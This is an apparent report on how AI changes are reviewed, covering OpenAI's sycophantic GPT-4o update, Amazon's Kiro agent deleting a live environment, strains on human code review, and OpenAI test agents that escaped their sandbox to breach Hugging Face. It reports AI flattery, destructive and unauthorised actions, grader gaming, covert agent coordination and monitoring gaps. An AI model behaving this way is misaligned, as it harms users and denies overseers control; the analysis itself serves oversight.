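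Approval also has to cover more than the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. The tests do not prove this, since Grok's answers also depend on the posts it retrieves. When someone asked for more transparency about these other methods, Babuschkin replied, "Good point". Even if a company put every prompt change through two-party review, it could still alter the same answers by retraining the model, and an employee could avoid the review the same way if retraining had no equivalent check.

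## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests in April 2025

A few weeks before someone bypassed xAI's review in the Grok case, OpenAI put a ChatGPT update through every stage of its own review and still released a faulty model. The update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

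### How OpenAI made and reviewed the update

OpenAI updates a model by training it further. The model first learns from examples of good answers. It then writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

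The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI then reviewed the combined model in four ways.

- **Offline evaluations** ran the model on prepared questions about mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
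- **Expert spot checks**, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", had experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge whether it behaved as it should.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might try to cause. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide. It measured invented facts and deception too, mainly to follow progress over time.
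- **A small A/B test** gave the new version to some users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

The A/B test resembled a canary release, except that it mainly showed whether people liked the product, not whether anything had gone wrong.

### Why every stage let it through

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the offline evaluations generally looked good. The safety evaluations had a similar gap and did not cover this case, in which the user meant no harm and the model was at fault.

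OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher identified the risk in 2021 and that Anthropic built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's own researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not yet made that work part of its release process.

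The A/B test was misleading because the model's fault improved its results. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. User approval was part of both the model's training and the evaluation of that training. This is an extreme case of correlated error, because a model that has learned to please people will do well in a test of whether it pleases them. Adding more users would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the fault.

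The expert testers did not rely on user ratings, and some of them objected, though accounts differ on how clearly. OpenAI says that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that they were more concerned with its tone and style and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up an internal chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's account implies that testers noticed a symptom without identifying the cause, but if the employees are right, the review found the fault before release.

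On either account, OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers. It launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) considered this decision the company's biggest miss.

The decision was more defensible at the time than it looks now. Testers presumably have vague doubts about many versions that turn out well, and a company that stopped for every one would release very little. But OpenAI apparently had no rule for what to do when testers' judgments conflicted with the metrics. It could have required someone to investigate an unexplained objection before launch, which might have taken a few days. Without such a rule, the testers could advise against the release but could not block it, so their check was much weaker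 than a bank's second signature.

### A change nobody can read

Fortune reported that, after the rollback, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's hidden prompt from before and after OpenAI changed it, and compared the two versions for wording that might have caused the flattery. Nobody can do the same with the training update, because it changed a vast quantity of numbers, and a reviewer could not tell from a list of those changes that the model had begun to flatter users.

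OpenAI had acknowledged a version of this problem in August 2024, when it announced a GPT-4o update in its *Model Release Notes*. It wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the answers had changed, but that how to measure and describe such changes was still a matter of research. In the entry for 25 April 2025, OpenAI wrote more confidently of "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes", but it still could not describe the update accurately.

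Reviewers could still read the training recipe. An engineer who saw a plan to reward thumbs-up ratings could have asked what kinds of answer earn them, and flattery is an obvious candidate. Such impact analysis can suggest which tests to run, but it cannot establish how strongly the finished model will show a given behaviour. Reviewers can find that out only by testing the model, and they can test only for problems they have thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a much later model, similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

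### Changes that interact

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately before it combines them. In its early assessment, each April change had looked beneficial alone, but together the changes may have weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. The flattering answer's total is still 0.6 points lower with one new signal and 0.2 points lower with two. With all three, it is 0.2 points higher, and training begins to push the model towards flattery. A team that tested the new signals one at a time, or even in pairs, would have found nothing wrong.

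Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical. Ten changes need ten separate tests, but they form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of one or more. A more practical approach is to test the final combination thoroughly, and OpenAI did evaluate the combined model. Interactions between changes can explain why the separate tests missed the sycophancy, but the evaluation of the combined model missed it because no test in the release process measured it.

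It is also uncertain how much the interaction mattered. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The Times investigation reports that staff traced the fault to how heavily they had weighted exchanges users liked. One badly weighted signal might have been enough to cause the problem. OpenAI could test this by retraining the model with one change removed at a time, but its 2 May account reports no such results.

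Combining changes also makes them harder to undo. A software team can often remove one faulty change and keep the rest. The April changes all fed into a single set of weights, so OpenAI had to withdraw the whole update, including its intended improvements to memory and to problem-solving in science and mathematics.

### What a small trial can detect

A trial on a few users can miss a harm simply because the harm is rare. If it occurs in a fraction *q* of conversations, the chance that one conversation is free of it is 1 − *q*. The chance that *n* independent conversations are all free of it is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one case is

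1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

The table applies this to a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. The last column shows the results if the trial's reviewers recognise only one case in ten, which has the same effect as making the harm ten times rarer.

| Conversations in the trial | Chance that the harm occurs at least once | Chance that someone recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
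| 300,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If a harm occurs in a fraction *q* of conversations, testers need about 3/*q* conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a rate of one in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations would miss the harm about nine times out of ten. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even one conversation per user each week would produce about 5,000 cases a week.

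The April fault, however, was common enough that users complained about it right away. Even if flattery spoiled only one conversation in ten, a trial of 30 conversations would have a 96% chance of including at least one example. OpenAI's A/B test must have included a great many, which the testers rated in the model's favour.

The harm to vulnerable users is closer to the cases in the table. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after releasing its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. ChatGPT may not have caused these signs, and the rate in April may have been different. At that rate, a trial would need about 4,300 users for a 95% chance of including at least one such person. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress, so its test could have included several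 such people without OpenAI knowing.

Showing that an update makes such users worse is also much harder than knowing that they are present. Suppose an update doubled the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%. With 10,000 users in each half of an A/B test, OpenAI would expect 7 cases with the old version and 14 with the new one, a gap that chance produces fairly often. With 100,000 in each half, the expected counts would be 70 and 140, a gap that would be hard to dismiss as chance. A harm that builds up over weeks of conversation might not appear in a short test of any size.

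### The rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It then spent two days watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

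Staging did not prevent the fault, but the rollback limited that version's time in general use to a few days. OpenAI could roll the model back because it ran it on its own servers and still had the old version. The prompt change was a useful stopgap but could not replace the rollback. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

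OpenAI expanded the update from a small test to every user in about two days and monitored it most closely after everyone had it. The two days of monitoring would have been more useful before the full release. If OpenAI had first paused at 1% of users, about 5 million people a week, it would still have received plenty of complaints without exposing the other 99% to the update.

A later rollback shows that monitoring can catch a problem without relying on users when it measures the right thing. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant the update to improve the length of answers, but its automated tools had detected an increase in content flags.

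The value of a rollback also depends on the version it restores. OpenAI went back to the late March version of GPT-4o, which was also sycophantic, according to the Times investigation. Chief executive Sam Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were at fault. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The worst of the flattery therefore lasted days, but a milder form remained in the default model.

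A rollback also cannot undo what people did on the chatbot's advice. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. It does not attribute these crises to the April update alone.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking a launch on qualitative evidence alone if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned, "in some cases", an opt-in "alpha" testing phase before launch, and promised to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

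In August 2025, OpenAI reported offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users. The A/B results are stronger evidence than the offline scores because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the same method produced both the reward and the offline scores, the model may have partly learned to score well with the grader.

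In October, OpenAI created further tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who show signs of mental illness, and by November it had made them part of its standard review before release. The safety sections of its 2026 system cards for everyday ChatGPT models include results on emotional reliance but no sycophancy score. OpenAI may still run the sycophancy test internally, but readers cannot check whether the improvement has lasted.

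There is less evidence that OpenAI kept the other two promises. Its release notes up to August 2026 do not mention an opt-in alpha phase. The nearest equivalent is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, a much narrower group than volunteers from the public. OpenAI listed known limitations with a voice update in June 2025, but its 2026 release notes for everyday models mostly describe improvements.

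The commitment to block launches is the hardest to assess, because OpenAI's system cards cover the models it released, not the versions it held back. The cards can show what test results the company accepted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on offline self-harm tests. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its online experiments, and launched the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also cites reassuring online experiments, though the declines it reports in emotional-reliance scores were not statistically significant.

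The August 2026 update is a clearer case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a statistically significant decline on simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the rate of unacceptable responses tripled, although OpenAI designed the conversations to be difficult and they don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI again launched the update after seeing no increase online, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

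This is better than in April 2025, because OpenAI now looks for the harm itself in its online experiments and publishes the unfavourable result. But favourable evidence from live users again outweighed a warning from another test. OpenAI does not give the size or length of these experiments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experiments could have detected a threefold increase in a rare harm.

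Commercial pressure could make it harder to block a launch. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

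## Amazon and the review of changes made with AI tools

A colleague can read a software change before it goes live, even when an AI agent wrote the code, whereas OpenAI's reviewers could not read what had changed in GPT-4o's weights. This check helps only if the colleague sees the change in time and reads it carefully. After outages at Amazon in December 2025 and March 2026, reporters and the company disagreed publicly over whether AI tools had weakened it.

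### The interruption of December 2025

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon's reply. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the software ran. The interruption to a system that customers use lasted 13 hours. Employees also described a second outage involving a tool called Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

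Amazon blames the interruption on a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that an engineer takes on to do a job). It says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It also told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, because the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

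These accounts conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Amazon's statement calls the interruption brief without giving its duration, and does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The newspaper's account does not rule out a misconfigured role. The two sides mainly disagree about whether to call the deletion or the misconfigured role the cause.

An engineer with the same role could have typed the same command, as Amazon says, but most people would hesitate before deleting a whole environment to fix one fault. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no counts that would let outsiders check. Its claim that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence is plausible in one respect, because many outages will involve such a tool by chance if most engineers use one every week. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused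 by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro.

After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, among other safeguards. The Decoder comments that this is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error. That criticism is a little unfair, since peer review also guards against user error. The Stack, a technology news site, makes the better objection that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's production access. The wording also doesn't make clear whether the peer approves each change or only an engineer's access. If a colleague approves only access for an afternoon, an agent could use it to make changes nobody has approved. Approval of each change would have required a second person to agree to the deletion.

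### An agent with its user's permissions

According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, AWS employees told the Financial Times that the company treats its AI tools as part of the person using them and gives them the same permissions as that person. The engineers in the disputed incidents did not need a second person's approval, so neither did their agents. This is compatible with both Amazon's account that the engineer's permissions were too broad and the employees' account that the agent inherited them.

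Under ordinary change control, the engineer who proposes a change often cannot carry it out herself. When an AI agent runs under her role, she describes a problem, and the agent chooses a fix and applies it to the live system with her permissions. The agent both proposes and makes the change, which removes the step where a colleague would have reviewed the proposal.

The engineer could still serve as the second party, because Amazon says that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. But the engineer's approval is a weaker check than a colleague's. Users configure which actions Kiro may take, so she can switch off the check, and the senior employee who spoke to the Financial Times said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". Even with the prompts on, an engineer who has approved many harmless steps may approve the next one without reading it. She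 also asked for the work and wants it finished. Under SLSA's two-party rule, an engineer and her agent would seem to count as only one person.

Permissions that were harmless when people held them also become risky when agents inherit them. A company may let an experienced engineer delete live environments because it trusts her almost never to do so, and for years the permission causes no trouble. An agent with the same permission can delete them as one more way to complete a task. People who review access rights usually ask whether a person needs a permission for her job. For agents, they also need to ask what would happen if software used that permission at any moment, at machine speed, based on a misunderstanding.

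If the agent acts under the engineer's name, an investigator may also be unable to tell from the logs which of them issued a command. Anthropic had a related problem with the agents that deleted jobs on its computing cluster, because it had no record it could use to confirm what they had meant to do.

A company can separate the two parties again by giving each agent its own identity and a smaller set of permissions that expire when the task ends. It can also require a colleague of the agent's user to approve any action that destroys data or shuts down a live system. Either measure would probably have prevented the December deletion, whichever account is correct, and so would a correctly configured role. However, narrow permissions slow an agent down because it has to stop and ask more often, and speed is the main reason for using one.

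### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to the Financial Times. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing account information and prices for about six hours. The incidents drew attention because several news organisations obtained internal documents.

Business Insider's reporting, which NDTV summarises, gives the most detail on causes. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. According to the documents, Amazon's AI tool Q helped trigger the incident, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, the site lost 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a change to the live system without using the formal documentation and approval process.

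Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce systems, traced a trend of incidents to the third quarter of 2025. He announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure can directly affect customers. For changes to these systems, engineers had to get two people to review their work, use an internal tool for documentation and approval, and pass automated checks based on Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction".

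The Financial Times reported a different rule, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The newspaper also saw two versions of a briefing for a meeting about the outages. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. They may have done so out of embarrassment or to correct a mistake.

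Amazon rejected much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools are false. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the outcome to user error and says its systems "allowed" the error to have a broader impact than it should have had.

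| Point | Internal documents, as reported | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Q partly triggered the 2 March incident; an early draft blamed AI-assisted changes for a longer trend | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| New approvals | Two reviewers for about 335 critical systems for 90 days; senior approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff | No new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |
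| Main weakness | Someone deployed a change outside the formal process on 5 March | Systems let one user error spread too far |

Amazon's denial contradicts the reported senior-approval rule but is compatible with the 90-day reset, which covered critical systems whether or not the engineer used AI. If the reset took place as Business Insider described it, Amazon could truthfully say that it had made no special rule for AI users.

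A rule that covers critical systems also fits the reported failures better than one triggered by AI use. A review requirement for AI-written code would have missed the wiki incident, because a person made that change after taking bad advice from an AI tool. A requirement for any AI-assisted change would have covered it, but only if the engineer had declared the assistance, since a reviewer cannot tell from a change whether AI suggested it. Neither requirement would have prevented the 5 March outage, because the company already had an approval process and somebody did not use it. The remedy there, as with xAI's prompt in May 2025, is a live system that blocks unapproved changes.

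It is less certain that a second reviewer would have caught the outdated advice, because a reviewer who consulted the same wiki or asked the same AI tool would probably have found the change correct. Amazon updated its internal guidance, which addresses this shared source of error more directly than a second approval does.

The 90 days should have ended in June 2026, but no results appear to be public. A fall in outages would be only weak evidence that the reset worked, because Amazon introduced it after an unusually bad week and the following weeks would probably have been better anyway.

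### Whether human reviewers can keep up

The best data on how AI tools affect human review come from another company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to code that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main version. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year.

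Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level. Some of that rise reflects other changes at the firm, though its size mattered more to reviewers than its cause. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was a rise to 1.46 times for developers using AI at April 2026 levels. They are cautious about the exact figure because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

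| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of developers also grew, so the firm's total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while its pool of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. Based on the percentages in the table, the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so reviewers as a group were doing more work but still falling behind.

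The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. The data don't show how carefully reviewers read the changes before these approvals, but the median reviewer had twice the load, and the changes had grown longer. Late in the study, the firm also began to let some pull requests through with only AI review and automatic approval.

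Changes that received a human comment were slow to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The firm's overall delays shrank again mainly because a smaller share of its changes went through this slower review.

If each change previously needed one reviewer, requiring two for every change would have doubled the load per reviewer again, to four times its starting level. Amazon's reported reset was more practical because it covered only about 335 systems and expired after 90 days. Strict review probably has to be selective when AI writes most of the code, as it did at the firm by the end of the study, when about 90% of pull requests carried the firm's "created by AI" label.

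### What a flat revert rate can show

He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed, despite the large drop in human review. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. Either reviewers and bots rejected more work, or developers abandoned more drafts because drafts had become easy to produce.

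The revert figures are good evidence that there was no sudden wave of faults obvious enough for engineers to revert the changes, but much weaker evidence that the code was as safe as before.

Whether the revert rate rose or fell depends on the denominator. In the study's model of heavy AI use, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level while pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so reverts fell per change but rose per developer per month. Customers experience faults over time, and they do not benefit from the extra successful changes that lower the percentage.

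Engineers also repair many faults by writing a new change, which does not count as a revert. Bug-fix pull requests rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests overall. There might have been more faults, or developers might have been clearing old ones because fixes now took less effort. The researchers had no issue-tracker data to show which. In an indirect test, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging AI-labelled work, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by about the same amount. This suggests that developers were busier, not that their code was worse, though the researchers could not check whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

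The study also counts pull requests that revert earlier changes without tracing which change each one undid, so it doesn't show whether a person had reviewed the withdrawn changes. Counting reverts misses faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures leave out defects, incidents and maintainability. An outage like Amazon's on 5 March would add at most one revert to the count, however much damage it did.

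The rate might also have stayed flat because the lost human reviews had caught few serious faults. Distinguishing this explanation from the others would require data on what the reviewers used to find.

### Coding agents inside AI laboratories

AI developers use coding agents on their own systems, including systems that may train and test later models. An unreviewed change to these systems could weaken the controls meant to contain a model. Researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, examine this risk in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They define loss of control inside a developer as losing the reliable ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made through AI in time to prevent serious harm.

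The researchers described a generic AI developer using public material from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They applied three safety engineering methods for finding accidents that arise from how parts of a system interact, even when each part works as designed. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* summarises their findings.

The researchers found no named owner in the public record for several important duties, including pausing or restricting a model and keeping access policy up to date. They found a named role that could approve a model for temporary use before an audit finished, but none responsible for withdrawing that approval. This is like a change-control process that has an approver but no one assigned to roll changes back. Someone inside each company may well hold these duties, but outsiders cannot confirm it, even for the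 assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use that a California law, SB 53, requires.

Timing was another weakness. OpenAI says it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with a reasoning model, and that the review arrives about 30 minutes after a session. Anthropic also reviews sessions after they end, and people there read roughly 30 summaries a week. A warning can therefore arrive after a colleague has approved the change or after it has merged. That delay is tolerable for a faulty edit that somebody can revert, but if an agent deletes an environment, a review half an hour later can only shorten the outage. When a developer switches to a new model, its monitoring rules may also be based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them.

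The third problem is that human reviewers tend to judge an agent's code by the agent's own explanation of what it did and why. If the explanation is wrong, a reviewer who relies on it repeats the agent's mistake, so their errors become more correlated even though the reviewer is no less skilled. A developer could reduce this effect by having reviewers read the code and write down what it does before they open the explanation, but this would take more time, which reviewers already lack.

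A similar dependence can build up over months. Agents write code, tests and documentation, which later agents and human reviewers use to judge what is normal. If agents consistently overlook a fault, the tests they write may not check for it either.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* identifies ways oversight could fail but does not estimate how often it does. The analysis relies on companies' public descriptions, and one of its methods assumes that deviations come from people doing their best under pressure, which would not hold if an agent were deliberately evading its controls. The researchers used language models to suggest and group failure scenarios, though they reviewed the output by hand.

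Evidence from He and colleagues, gathered outside the AI laboratories, partly tests the worry about passive reviewers. After June 2025, AI-labelled pull requests were no less likely to receive human review than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Reviewers at that firm apparently did not approve AI work with less scrutiny than other work. It is unknown whether their comments addressed the code or the agent's description of it.

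### A second model as the second reviewer

If people cannot read all the code, a developer can have another model review it. A model does not tire, so its miss rate should not rise with the volume of code, as a person's may. But its errors may not be independent of those made by the model that wrote the code.

Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that their errors correlate. The correlation was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and it was also higher between models that were individually accurate. Goel and colleagues argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that such similarity makes one model less effective at supervising another.

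Using a reviewer model from a different developer should reduce the overlap. Choosing the most accurate model available should reduce the number of misses but tends to increase the overlap, which cancels part of the gain.

The main measure that Kim and colleagues used cannot be put into the formula for correlated error. They took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer, but the formula requires the rate at which both are wrong. If two models failed on exactly the same questions but always chose different wrong answers, their agreement would be zero although *r* would be 1. The measure is meaningless in code review, where there is only one way to miss a fault, so two reviewers who both miss it always count as agreeing.

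Goel and colleagues' metric also counts agreement on correct answers and uses the probabilities that models assign to their answers. It is a fuller measure of similarity, but it does not measure the correlation between misses either. Both papers therefore support the direction of the effect, but neither provides a value of *r* for code review.

A developer could measure that value itself by planting known faults in code and having two models review it separately. If each misses a share *p* of the faults and both miss a share *m*, rearranging the formula gives

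*r* = (*m* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Suppose there are 200 planted faults and each model misses 40, with 26 misses in common. Then *p* is 0.2, *m* is 0.13 and *r* is about 0.56. The second model catches 14 of the 40 faults that the first missed, or 35%. An independent reviewer with the same miss rate would have caught 32 of the 40.

A test that uses planted faults may still overstate how well the reviewer catches real ones. The faults left in an agent's finished code are those it failed to notice while writing, and a reviewer built on the same model may be prone to miss them too. Starting the reviewer afresh, without the writing agent's notes, might help. The developer could measure how much by running the test with real faults from past agent-written changes.

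Fixed rules fail in different ways from people or models. A rule that blocks the deletion of a live environment until a colleague approves does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. It would have stopped Kiro in December, but it would not have helped with an outdated wiki. Treadwell's plan for Amazon's retail systems included both fixed rules and AI-based safeguards, which he called "deterministic and agentic".

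When rules and models check most changes, people can concentrate on those where a mistake would do the most harm. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The firm they studied let human review shrink as the volume of changes grew, and its main measure, the number of merged pull requests, did not reflect the decline in review.

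## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Unlike the agent that deleted a live environment at Amazon, which used permissions its engineer already had, these agents had no authorisation to act on Hugging Face's systems. They were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part.

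At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. They identified about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). About 700 agents joined the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

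Staging failed to stop a test from damaging live systems, including another company's. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs at least three times before the breach, and each time they let testing continue or restarted it.

### The decisions from May to July

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The package store is an internal service from which agents could install software.

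| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another in the package store | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Responders traced an alert to the evaluation; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
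| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store, which failed | Took it offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Traced an alert to the evaluation and began stopping it |
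| 20 July | | Linked the activity to Hugging Face |

Agents left the first notes while working on tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files but had no internet access. Another left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They did not have to break in, because OpenAI had given them all the same login to the store.

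By 27 June, the responders knew that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. They may have thought the activity was part of the test, since OpenAI had told the agents to break into software and an alert about a break-in would not have looked strange.

OpenAI intervened on 5 July, so the failure that week was in the restart. Its fixes closed the route the agents had used but did not address why separate agents were cooperating or looking for internet access. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although colleagues had seen it in May and June.

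OpenAI then failed to notice the breach. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned of its role in the attack. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them while responding to the attack.

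Stopping the agents also took time. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. A company needs an accurate list of where a model is running to stop it completely. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work on the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another copy still in use.

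### Why the test was more dangerous than ordinary use

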